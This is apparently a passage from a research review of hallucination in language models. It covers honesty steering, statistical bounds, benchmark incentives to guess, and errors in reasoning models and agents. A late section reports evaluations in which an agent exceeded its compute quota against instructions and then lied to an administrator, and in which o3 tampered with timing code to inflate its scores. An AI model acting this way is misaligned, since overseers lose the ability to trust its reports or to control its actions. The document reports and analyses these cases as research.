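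They then trained the model to move its activations for $x$ towards the target $r$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the shift. Honesty scores improved by 6.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 per cent for the 13-billion one. A plain instruction to be honest and truthful improved them by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent, so neither method was consistently better. In both cases, part of the gain could come from more evasive answers, which also raise the score. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* also adjusts activations to make models more honest.

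If pushing a model's activations in one direction reduces lying, then its internal state contains something related to honesty that affects its output. This may represent an instruction to behave honestly more than a belief about any particular fact, because the two inputs differed only in their instructions.

### Different faults with the same score

Despite these difficulties, combining honesty and accuracy in one score causes practical problems. For example, two models might each make 100 statements in situations where a falsehood would be useful. In this example, whenever either model contradicts its belief, the belief is true and the statement is false.

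| Model | True beliefs | Statements that contradict a true belief | True statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| A's successor | 98 | 25 | 73 |

A and B get the same score for true statements but need different remedies. Retrieval could supply the facts that B lacks, but it would do little about A's 20 lies because A already had the right answers. Training the models to say what they believe would help A but leave B's errors unchanged. A's successor scores higher than A although it lies more often, because its gains in knowledge outweigh the extra lies.

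Users would also have to take different precautions with A and B. B makes errors where its knowledge is limited, so a user can be more careful with obscure subjects. With A, a user would need to check the answers where someone benefits from a lie. If A works for the phone shop, its answers about the history of Portugal may be excellent, but a customer should check its answer about whether the phone is waterproof.

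Evans and colleagues prefer laws and industry standards that check whether an AI system's statements are true, rather than whether the system believes them. Nobody can yet verify the beliefs of an arbitrary system, and a developer could deliberately make a system's beliefs hard to interpret. A rule that required only honesty would also create a bad incentive. If training penalised a shop's AI assistant for contradicting its beliefs but rewarded it for falsely calling a phone waterproof, the assistant could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the claim. Evans and colleagues call this *strategic delusion*. A standard based on truth would still count the claim against the shop. To correct the assistant, however, its developer needs to know whether it holds a false belief or is contradicting a true one.

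## Explanations of hallucination: lists of causes and training incentives

Most surveys explain hallucination with a list of causes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) instead proves that, under certain conditions, a model will state some falsehoods even if everything it trained on is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this proof and argues that later training leaves many of these falsehoods in place because the usual tests reward guessing. Both papers are mainly about factual errors, not departures from a supplied document.

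### The lists in the surveys

Ji and colleagues divide the causes into two groups. The first is training data in which the text a program learns to write contains information missing from its source, as in the BBC introductions that Maynez and colleagues studied. Another example is WIKIBIO, which pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. 62 per cent of these sentences contain information that isn't in the box. In casual conversation, such mismatches are part of the task, since a good reply often adds something new.

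The second group of causes covers training and inference, the stage at which a model produces text. A model may learn false associations, use the wrong part of the source, or rely on its stored knowledge over the source. Another cause is *exposure bias*. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it continues from its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to more.

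In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues give a longer list under three headings.

| Stage | Causes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | False or biased text; facts that are rare, recent or under copyright; fine-tuning data that introduces new facts | A model blames the disease phenylketonuria on the haemoglobin gene (the cause is mutations in another gene, PAH) |
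| Training | Exposure bias; fine-tuning that never lets the model decline; human feedback that favours agreeable answers | A model gives an answer it has internally marked as wrong, to agree with the user |
| Inference | Random sampling; too much attention to nearby words; limits of the final layer; failures of reasoning | A model that has learned "A is B" can't answer a question about B |

Neither survey ranks its causes. Ji and colleagues name a "main cause" only within the data group. Huang and colleagues call data the principal contributor to hallucination but give no measurement. To rank the causes, researchers would have to vary one while holding the others fixed. Ji and colleagues cite one result close to such a test. Models still hallucinated after training on data with very little mismatch, so mismatched data can't be the only cause.

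A single error can also fit several causes on the list. When a model names Urraca, the wife of Afonso II, as his mother, the reason may be that texts about him are rare, that those texts often mention her, that the software happened to sample a less likely name, or that fine-tuning never taught the model to decline. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the error. A developer can still use the list to find things to fix, but it doesn't show which to fix first.

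Many of the entries explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one. A person who has never heard of phenylketonuria would normally say so. Huang and colleagues address this in their entry on fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually supplies an answer to every question, so the model sees no examples of declining to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala start from an idealised world in which each training document contains at most one fact, every fact is true, and nothing changes. The facts are arbitrary, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, so nobody could infer the missing facts from the others.

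Their argument uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then roughly 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the factual statements in a model's training text appear only once, about 20 per cent of the factual statements in further text of the same kind will be new to the model.

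A model that imitates this text well will therefore produce new statements about 20 per cent of the time. It can't distinguish new truths from new falsehoods, and there are far more falsehoods, because Tuesday's lunch could have been almost anything. Nearly all its new statements will be false. With $n$ training documents and $M$ the share of facts that appear once, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

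This holds with at least 99 per cent probability if the facts missing from the training data are all about equally likely. *Miscalibration* here measures how far the model's probabilities for statements differ from their frequency in real text. If the training data contain a million statements about lunches, half of which appear only once, and there are ten million possible falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate at least 49.3 per cent of the time when it writes about lunches.

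The bound is much weaker when there are fewer ways to be wrong. There are 364 wrong dates for a birthday, so the third term is $300/364$, or 0.82. The bound can then be above zero only if more than 82 per cent of the birthday statements appear only once. Accepting 90 per cent certainty instead of 99 reduces the third term to about 0.08.

$M$ is a share of mentions, not people. If 1,000 statements about birthdays include 800 about Einstein and one each about 200 other people, $M$ is 20 per cent, even though 200 of the 201 people appear only once. The hallucination rate is weighted the same way, since the model will also write about Einstein most of the time.

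Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for some familiar errors. Their bound doesn't explain why models invent references, because most books and articles appear several times in a large collection of text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store all the references. The bound also doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn, or in summaries, which a program can check against their sources. So the proof doesn't cover most of what Huang and colleagues call faithfulness hallucination.

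It also weakens two of the surveys' explanations. Hallucination doesn't require false or outdated training text, because the idealised data contains neither. Producing text one word at a time isn't a cause by itself, since any set of probabilities for whole documents can be written as probabilities for each next word. Kalai and Vempala accept that writing word by word may still cause errors in practice, because a real model has limited computing power and can start a sentence that has no true ending.

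*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that this framework has no notion of truth beyond the text. The framework counts a statement as a fact if the kind of text the model learned from could contain it, so popular myths in that text also count as facts. This is close to the training-data standard in *HalluLens*, except that a true statement the model hasn't seen still counts as a fact.

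### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues generalise the proof by comparing two tasks. One is to generate valid statements. The other is to sort a pile of statements, half taken from true training text and half picked at random from the plausible errors, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting if one treats a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of errors. With $V$ as the set of valid statements,

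$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text.

The bound holds because both kinds of classification mistake lead to errors in generated text. If the model classifies a false statement as true, it gives that statement a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If it classifies a true statement as false, it gives that statement too little probability, and the missing probability must go to other statements. Other true statements below the threshold can take at most $|V|/|E|$ of it in total, and $\delta$ limits how much can go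 to statements above the threshold, so the remainder goes to errors.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10 per cent of answers as valid or wrong, its error rate when writing answers will be at least 19.5 per cent minus $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate text. If $\delta$ were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would bring the model closer to its training text, so training shouldn't stop there.

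They also prove a new version of the result on facts seen once. It allows for prompts and for "I don't know", and it works much better for birthdays. If $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and every question has at least $m$ wrong answers, then with 99 per cent probability

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

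Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a hallucination rate of at least 20 per cent. The guaranteed minimum approaches 20 per cent only with a great deal of data, as the table shows for $s = 0.2$, $m = 364$ and $\delta = 0$.

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
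| 100 million | 18.0% |

The proof gives only a minimum error rate, so a model for which that minimum is low may still make many errors. Still, unlike the surveys' lists of causes, the theory predicts roughly how the error rate should vary with the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. The direction of this prediction fits a finding that Huang and colleagues report, that models answer more accurately about subjects with more documents in the training data.

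Kalai and colleagues' theory adds to the lists of causes rather than replacing them. Their additional causes include models unsuited to a task, problems too hard to compute, questions unlike the training data, and false training text. They don't rank these causes either. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model reads text in chunks of several letters, so this error has little to do with rare facts.

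### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In 2024 Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued that hallucination is inevitable. They treated both a language model and the truth as functions that map questions to answers, and defined hallucination as any difference between the two. They then used a standard argument from the theory of computation to show that any model must differ from the truth on some question. By this definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination if the question has a different correct answer.

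Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a model that doesn't hallucinate. It would consist of a calculator and a database of answers to questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, and would answer "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' proof that no model can answer every question correctly, because the model avoids false answers by leaving most questions unanswered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, but that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain.

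Kalai and Vempala's result applies only to calibrated models, so it gives Xu's team less support than the paper's title suggests. The database model outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, so it isn't calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. It could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, with confidence that matches its accuracy, so a developer doesn't have to make a model misjudge its own confidence to stop it hallucinating.

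### Marks for guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that the marking used by most benchmarks works against this. Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday earns an average of $1/365$ of a point, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

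If a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions with four options each, it scores 50 by declining to answer the rest and 62.5 on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

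Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worth

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points on average, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table shows what an answer is worth at four thresholds, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

| Chance of being right | $t=0$ (no penalty) | $t=0.5$ (penalty 1) | $t=0.75$ (penalty 3) | $t=0.9$ (penalty 9) |
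|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above two thirds.

Several national exams already deduct marks for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite Ji's survey for earlier uses of such penalties in hallucination research. They propose two changes. The first is to state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when it is high and a bold one when it is low, but if the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust and do well in both cases. The second is to add penalties to the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, because a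 separate hallucination test has little effect if every prominent ranking still rewards guessing.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Kalai and colleagues show how a model should behave to score well on a test, but not that developers train models to score well on these particular tests. Their table lists how ten benchmarks mark answers, and a company may reward its models quite differently during training. Other parts of training would encourage guessing even if nobody published a ranking, and new marking rules for benchmarks would not change them. Huang and colleagues had already noted that fine-tuning often includes no refusals and that human raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a true one.

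One reply is that benchmarks also affect which models developers release. A developer who compares two versions by accuracy will tend to release the one that guesses more, whatever caused the guessing. This is plausible, since companies advertise these scores, but training the same model under both marking schemes and comparing the results would be more convincing.

A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. Suppose a model estimates that its answers are 80 per cent likely to be right when only 60 per cent are. At $t = 0.75$ it will answer rather than abstain, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A model with high confidence that Afonso's mother was Urraca would also answer and be penalised.

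Some evidence suggests that models can make such estimates. GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Penalties during training might also teach a model to judge its chances better, because it would lose points for overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models adjust their answers to a stated threshold, and suggest checking by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds. Vempala (2025) presented the same scoring idea in a talk. The claim in a published summary that it would eliminate hallucinations is too strong, because a model can be confidently wrong under any scoring rule.

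Users may not want a model that declines as often as the most cautious ones in *HalluLens* did, and a company that offers one could lose customers to a competitor whose assistant always answers. A stated confidence threshold helps a little, because users could choose one to suit the harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues recognise that "I don't know" is a crude alternative to guessing. A model that can't give an exact birthday might still correctly place it in autumn, but their scoring rule does not include a score for a vague but useful answer.

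### The test with stated penalties in 2026

A revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It proposes "open-rubric" evaluations, in which the instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. These are meant to test whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is higher, while still answering as accurately as it can.

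*Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the notes published with the code, describes an experiment in which four leading models answered the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA under different instructions about when to abstain. The experiment can show whether finished models respond to what they are told about penalties. Because it doesn't retrain any models, it can't show whether changing the marking during training would reduce hallucination.

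Earlier results suggest that models will differ in how they respond to a stated penalty for wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that two small models expressed uncertainty much more often when they were permitted to say "I don't know". But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday even though the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew. Neither result shows whether a model can distinguish a penalty of 1 from a penalty of 9.

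### How later surveys list causes

Surveys published after the September 2025 paper, including those by Alansari and Luqman and by Lamba and colleagues, still organise causes by stage. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* instead separates the effects of prompts from causes within the model, but it doesn't make incentives a main category either.

The incentive argument is hard to place in such a scheme, because the way a benchmark scores answers can affect how developers train a model, which version they release and what they try to improve next. Lamba and colleagues put benchmarks in a separate category from the causes of hallucination, but if Kalai and colleagues are right, a benchmark's scoring rule can be one of those causes.

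## How the surveys hold up for reasoning models and agents

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer. An *agent* is a model that can also act, for example by searching the web, running code or changing files. The surveys' main categories date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers mostly judged single replies. A reasoning model can also make errors in its steps, and an agent can misreport what it did.

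### More answers and more errors from o3

In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card reporting the company's own tests of them. The system card compares them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. The table gives the results as percentages. The "neither" columns are 100 minus the two published figures, assuming both are shares of all questions.

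| Model | PersonQA: correct | Hallucinated | Neither | SimpleQA: correct | Hallucinated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1, although it also answered more questions correctly. OpenAI explains this by saying that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, but adds that the cause needs more research. It attributes o4-mini's results to the model's size, since smaller models know less about the world.

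The "neither" column for PersonQA fits this explanation. It falls from 37 for o1 to 8 for o3, presumably because o3 declined far less often. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and hallucinated 17 more times. At o1's error rate of about one in four answers, o3 would have hallucinated on 23 questions instead of 33. But the questions o1 left unanswered were probably harder than the rest, so one would expect a higher error rate on them.

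This reading depends on an assumption about what the percentages are shares of, which OpenAI doesn't make clear. OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but o1's two SimpleQA figures add up to 91%, not the roughly 100% expected if both covered only attempted answers.

If a hallucination costs $\lambda$ points for every point that a correct answer earns, o3 scores higher than o1 on PersonQA if

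$$59 - 33\lambda > 47 - 16\lambda, \quad\text{that is, if } \lambda < 0.71.$$

On SimpleQA, $\lambda$ must be below 0.29. A developer who looked only at accuracy would prefer o3 on both tests, which is the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe.

These figures don't show that reasoning makes models hallucinate more, because o1 is a reasoning model too. OpenAI trained all three models with reinforcement learning on chains of thought, and it doesn't report which later changes made o3 more likely to answer.

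Newer reasoning models still make many false or badly sourced claims, as GPT-5.2 did on HalluHard. But HalluHard requires sources on difficult subjects, so its rates can't show whether models have become better or worse since o3.

### The same models with and without reasoning

A fairer test of reasoning uses the same model with and without it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave small open models multiple-choice questions, either with or without an instruction to work step by step. They measured accuracy, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options (lower entropy means the model is more certain), and how well those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC).

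The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B and for a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 science questions, and MMLU has 14,042 questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Model and test | Accuracy, % | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 97.7 | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama, MMLU | 80.8 → 91.6 | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
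| DeepSeek's version, ARC-Challenge | 67.4 → 87.9 | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek's version, MMLU | 54.6 → 77.4 | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Step-by-step prompting made these two models considerably more accurate. Cheng and colleagues tried three styles of prompt on three sets of questions, and accuracy rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of model, prompt and question set. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points in the remaining one, and AUROC fell in all 18.

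DeepSeek's version of Llama was less accurate than the ordinary Llama on every test, with or without reasoning. Yet with reasoning it was more confident in its answers, even on MMLU, where it got 23 per cent of questions wrong, compared with 8 per cent for Llama. Training a model to imitate a reasoning model's output may therefore increase its confidence more than its factual knowledge. But the ordinary Llama had separately been trained to follow instructions, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

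The fall in AUROC matters to anyone who relies on uncertainty to detect errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun and says summer, though the correct answer is early January. When the model answers without reasoning, the detector gives the answer a high hallucination score. If the model first writes several sensible-looking steps about the Earth's orbit, it reaches the same wrong answer, but the score is only average. By the time the model gives its answer, the steps it has written have made that answer the likely continuation.

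Part of the fall may occur because reasoning corrects low-confidence mistakes and leaves high-confidence ones, which are harder to detect. On ARC-Challenge, Llama's errors fell from about 111 to 27, and an AUROC based on 27 errors is also imprecise. But DeepSeek's results suggest that reasoning also adds confidence, because its wrong answers tended to get lower probabilities than its correct ones without reasoning and similarly high probabilities with it.

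Reasoning can be worth using even if it makes hallucination detectors less accurate. On MMLU, it removed 56 per cent of Llama's errors. A detector used without reasoning would have to catch more than 56 per cent of the errors to leave fewer undetected than reasoning alone does, and it would also raise false alarms. People who set a detector's threshold on answers produced without reasoning and then switch to a reasoning model lose the most.

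Cheng and colleagues then tested several detectors on answers to open questions and on news summaries. Detectors that compare repeated answers were the most robust. Those that read internal states or ask the model how certain it is were affected more, and the advanced ones lost their usual advantage over simple perplexity. The team left out fact-checkers and classifiers trained on labelled examples, so their result doesn't cover the claim checking that Min and colleagues introduced or the trained probes that did best in *PARALLAX*.

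The benefit from reasoning also depended on how the team graded open answers. On questions from HaluEval, reasoning raised Llama's share of correct answers from 30 to 37 per cent when the team matched the text of the reference answer, and from 40 to 77 per cent when it compared meanings. A paper that reported only one of these results could make reasoning look either mildly useful or very effective.

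### Errors inside a chain of reasoning

The surveys' closest category for reasoning errors is logical inconsistency, which Huang and colleagues use for steps that contradict one another or the final answer. This category fits their equation but works less well for three other errors.

A model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. Suppose it reasons that Afonso II's father was Afonso III, that Afonso III married Dulce of Barcelona, and that Afonso II's mother was therefore Dulce. The answer is correct, but Afonso III was Afonso II's son, and Dulce married Sancho I. The reasoning has no logical inconsistency, because the steps agree with one another and the conclusion follows from them. The two false steps are factual contradictions.

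A test that grades only final answers would miss both errors. These errors may not matter to someone who wanted the name, but they matter to a student using the steps to learn the family tree. The category does apply if a wrong step conflicts with the right answer, as when a model writes $2x = 9$ and then $x = 4$.

The reasoning a model writes may not be what produced its answer. In the earlier example, a user asks for Afonso's mother and adds, "I think it was Urraca." The model writes a paragraph about royal marriages and concludes that it was Urraca. If it answers Dulce whenever the remark is missing, the remark probably decided the answer, although the written reasoning never mentions it.

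The text can be consistent with itself, so logical inconsistency doesn't apply. The conclusion about Urraca is a factual contradiction, but if the user had guessed Dulce, every sentence could be true and the reasons would still be a false account of how the model chose. Comparing sentences won't reveal this fault, so a tester has to change the question and see whether the answer changes. Huang and colleagues list agreeing with the user among the causes of hallucination, but none of their types covers a false account of the model's reasons.

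A model may invent a tool result. For example, it may say that it searched an archive and found a charter naming Dulce when it never ran a search. The software's log can show that no search took place. The model contradicts itself, and so commits a logical inconsistency, only if the log counts as part of its output. Context inconsistency doesn't clearly fit, because Huang's team define it by information that the *user* provided. The most natural label is factual contradiction, since the claim "I searched the archive" is false, but a checker couldn't establish that from an encyclopedia.

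| Error | What a checker needs | Logical inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|
| $2x = 8$, so $x = 3$ | The text of the answer | Yes |
| False steps that lead validly to "Dulce" | Facts about the family | No |
| Reasons that did not decide the answer | The same question without the user's remark | No |
| A search that never took place | The software's log | Only if the log counts as output |

Alansari and Luqman trace logical inconsistency to flawed inference or unstable chains of reasoning, but that explanation doesn't help with any of the three cases. The category is still useful for contradictions that a reader can see in the text. A long chain gives a checker more text to search for them, but it also gives the model more room to justify a wrong answer without contradicting itself.

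### What an agent did and what it reports

OpenAI's system card also describes tests of agents by two outside organisations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an agent 100 computing credits for an urgent task that needed more, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, it said it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another explanation for its success.

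A checker with access to the log could call this reply a factual contradiction, or a logical inconsistency if the agent's actions count as its earlier output. Neither label records the most important fact, that the agent had the correct information. Apollo treats the case as strategic deception. Its tests give a model a goal and strongly nudge it to pursue that goal, so they show that such behaviour is possible but do not measure how often it would occur in ordinary use.

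METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, asked o3 to make a computing operation run faster. In 5 of 24 attempts, the model tampered with the scoring. One method was to replace the timing functions with ones that recorded an implausibly short run.

If an agent then reported that time to a user, the report would match the tool's output but still be wrong about the program. A faithfulness check with the tool's output as its source would pass the report. The surveys generally assume that the source exists before the model starts and that the model can't change it, which is true of a news article but not of a file the agent can edit.

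### Errors that pass from one agent to another

Developers also connect several agents so that each uses what the others have written. Suppose one agent writes that Urraca of Castile was the mother of Afonso II. A second agent, asked for Afonso's maternal grandfather, correctly identifies Urraca's father as Alfonso VIII of Castile and gives him as the answer. That answer is false, but the second agent's only mistake was relying on the first agent's claim.

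Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, studied whether such errors grow or shrink. They ran 500 chains on ten subjects with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, which produced 1,250 responses. Each agent received the original prompt and everything the earlier agents had written. The team split the responses into atomic claims and gave each response a hallucination score $H$ from 0 to 1. They compared the last agent in a chain with the first:

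$$A = \frac{H(\text{last})}{H(\text{first})}$$

In chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so $A$ was about 0.64. But factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9 to 76.9 per cent. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which later agents suppress hallucinations but lose some correct information.

The way they calculate the score offers another explanation. Part of it comes from a language model acting as judge, and the rest from a formula. For a claim $c$, let $s$ be its similarity to the closest reference fact, and $\psi$ its resemblance to known patterns of hallucination. With $\lambda$ setting the weight of the patterns, the formula is

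$$r(c) = \frac{(1 - s) + \lambda\psi}{1 + \lambda}.$$

The team's definition of $\psi$ gives 0.5 to a claim with no similarity to any pattern. If $\lambda$ is 1, a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly therefore scores 0.25, not zero. A sentence that names Urraca instead of Dulce may be worded almost identically to the reference fact. With a similarity of 0.9, it would score 0.30, only 0.05 more than the true sentence.

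So a score of 0.422 doesn't mean that 42 per cent of the claims were false, and a lower score may partly mean that later agents worded their sentences more like the reference facts. That would explain how the score improved by a third while accuracy fell slightly. The accuracy figures are easier to interpret, and they provide no evidence that passing an answer through more agents makes it more reliable. Jang and colleagues' medical agents also had mixed results, with fewer contradictions but more fabrications.

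### How far behind the surveys are

None of the three broad surveys from 2025 and 2026 treats reasoning models or agents as a main subject.

| Survey | Reasoning | Search | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, journal version | A type of hallucination and a cause | A chapter on the limits of retrieval | No chapter |
| Alansari and Luqman | One of four groups of remedies | A group of detectors and a group of remedies | No chapter |
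| Lamba and colleagues | In passing | Retrieval and fact-checking as remedies | No chapter |

Huang and colleagues list reasoning failures among the causes of hallucination, since a model may know each fact it needs and still fail to combine them. Alansari and Luqman instead emphasise reasoning as a remedy, describing step-by-step prompting and similar techniques as newer methods that structure and check a model's reasoning. The results from Cheng's team support both views, since reasoning removed many errors but made the remaining ones harder to detect. However, both surveys mostly describe reasoning as something a user or developer adds to an ordinary model, while o3 reasons without being prompted to.

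Lamba and colleagues mention that recent models can reason, and cite the technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, but they don't discuss o1, o3 or DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They cite a 2025 survey of training methods for reasoning models only as a source on correcting training data. They also want benchmarks to examine chains of reasoning as well as final answers, which is good advice, but they offer no way to classify errors in that reasoning.

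The age of a survey's references gives a rough measure of how far behind it is.

| Survey | Published | Recent work it cites | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | January 2025 (journal) | A study of fine-tuning, May 2024 | At most 8 months |
| Alansari and Luqman | October 2025 | Cossio's taxonomy, August 2025 | At most 2 months |
| Lamba and colleagues | August 2026 | A study of data filtering, February 2025 | 18 months |

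The gaps for the first two surveys are upper limits, because either may cite something newer. One of the examples used by Huang's team mentions Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024, so they were still updating their text that summer. For Lamba's team, the table uses the newest hallucination study they cite by other researchers that can be dated to a month. They also cite two newer papers of their own, one from September 2025.

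The newest survey, by Lamba and colleagues, is therefore the furthest behind. They searched for work published between 2020 and 2025, which excluded anything from 2026. But their references also omit two documents from within those years, OpenAI's system card and the September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Slow publication doesn't fully explain the gap, and a survey's date is a poor guide to how current it is.

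### What has aged and what still works

The surveys' lists of models have become outdated fastest. Alansari and Luqman named Bard as a leading model in October 2025, although Google had dropped that name in February 2024. Scores become outdated almost as quickly, because each one applies to a particular model.

The methods covered in the surveys have held up unevenly. Reasoning models already do by default what a survey recommends when it suggests step-by-step prompting, and its advice on uncertainty-based detectors needs to be retested on those models. Retrieval is more useful than before, since agents can run their own searches and correct an outdated answer before the user sees it.

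The surveys' distinctions have held up better. For example, the difference between contradicting a source and adding to it also applies to tool logs. An agent that reports ten search results when the log lists eight contradicts the log, while one that describes a page it never opened adds information that isn't in the log.

The distinction between factuality and faithfulness is particularly useful when several agents work together. In the example about Afonso II, both agents made false statements, but the second was faithful to the text it had received. A developer should therefore correct the first agent's facts and have the second check what it receives. But the developer needs a record of what text each agent received and which agent wrote that text to apply the distinction.
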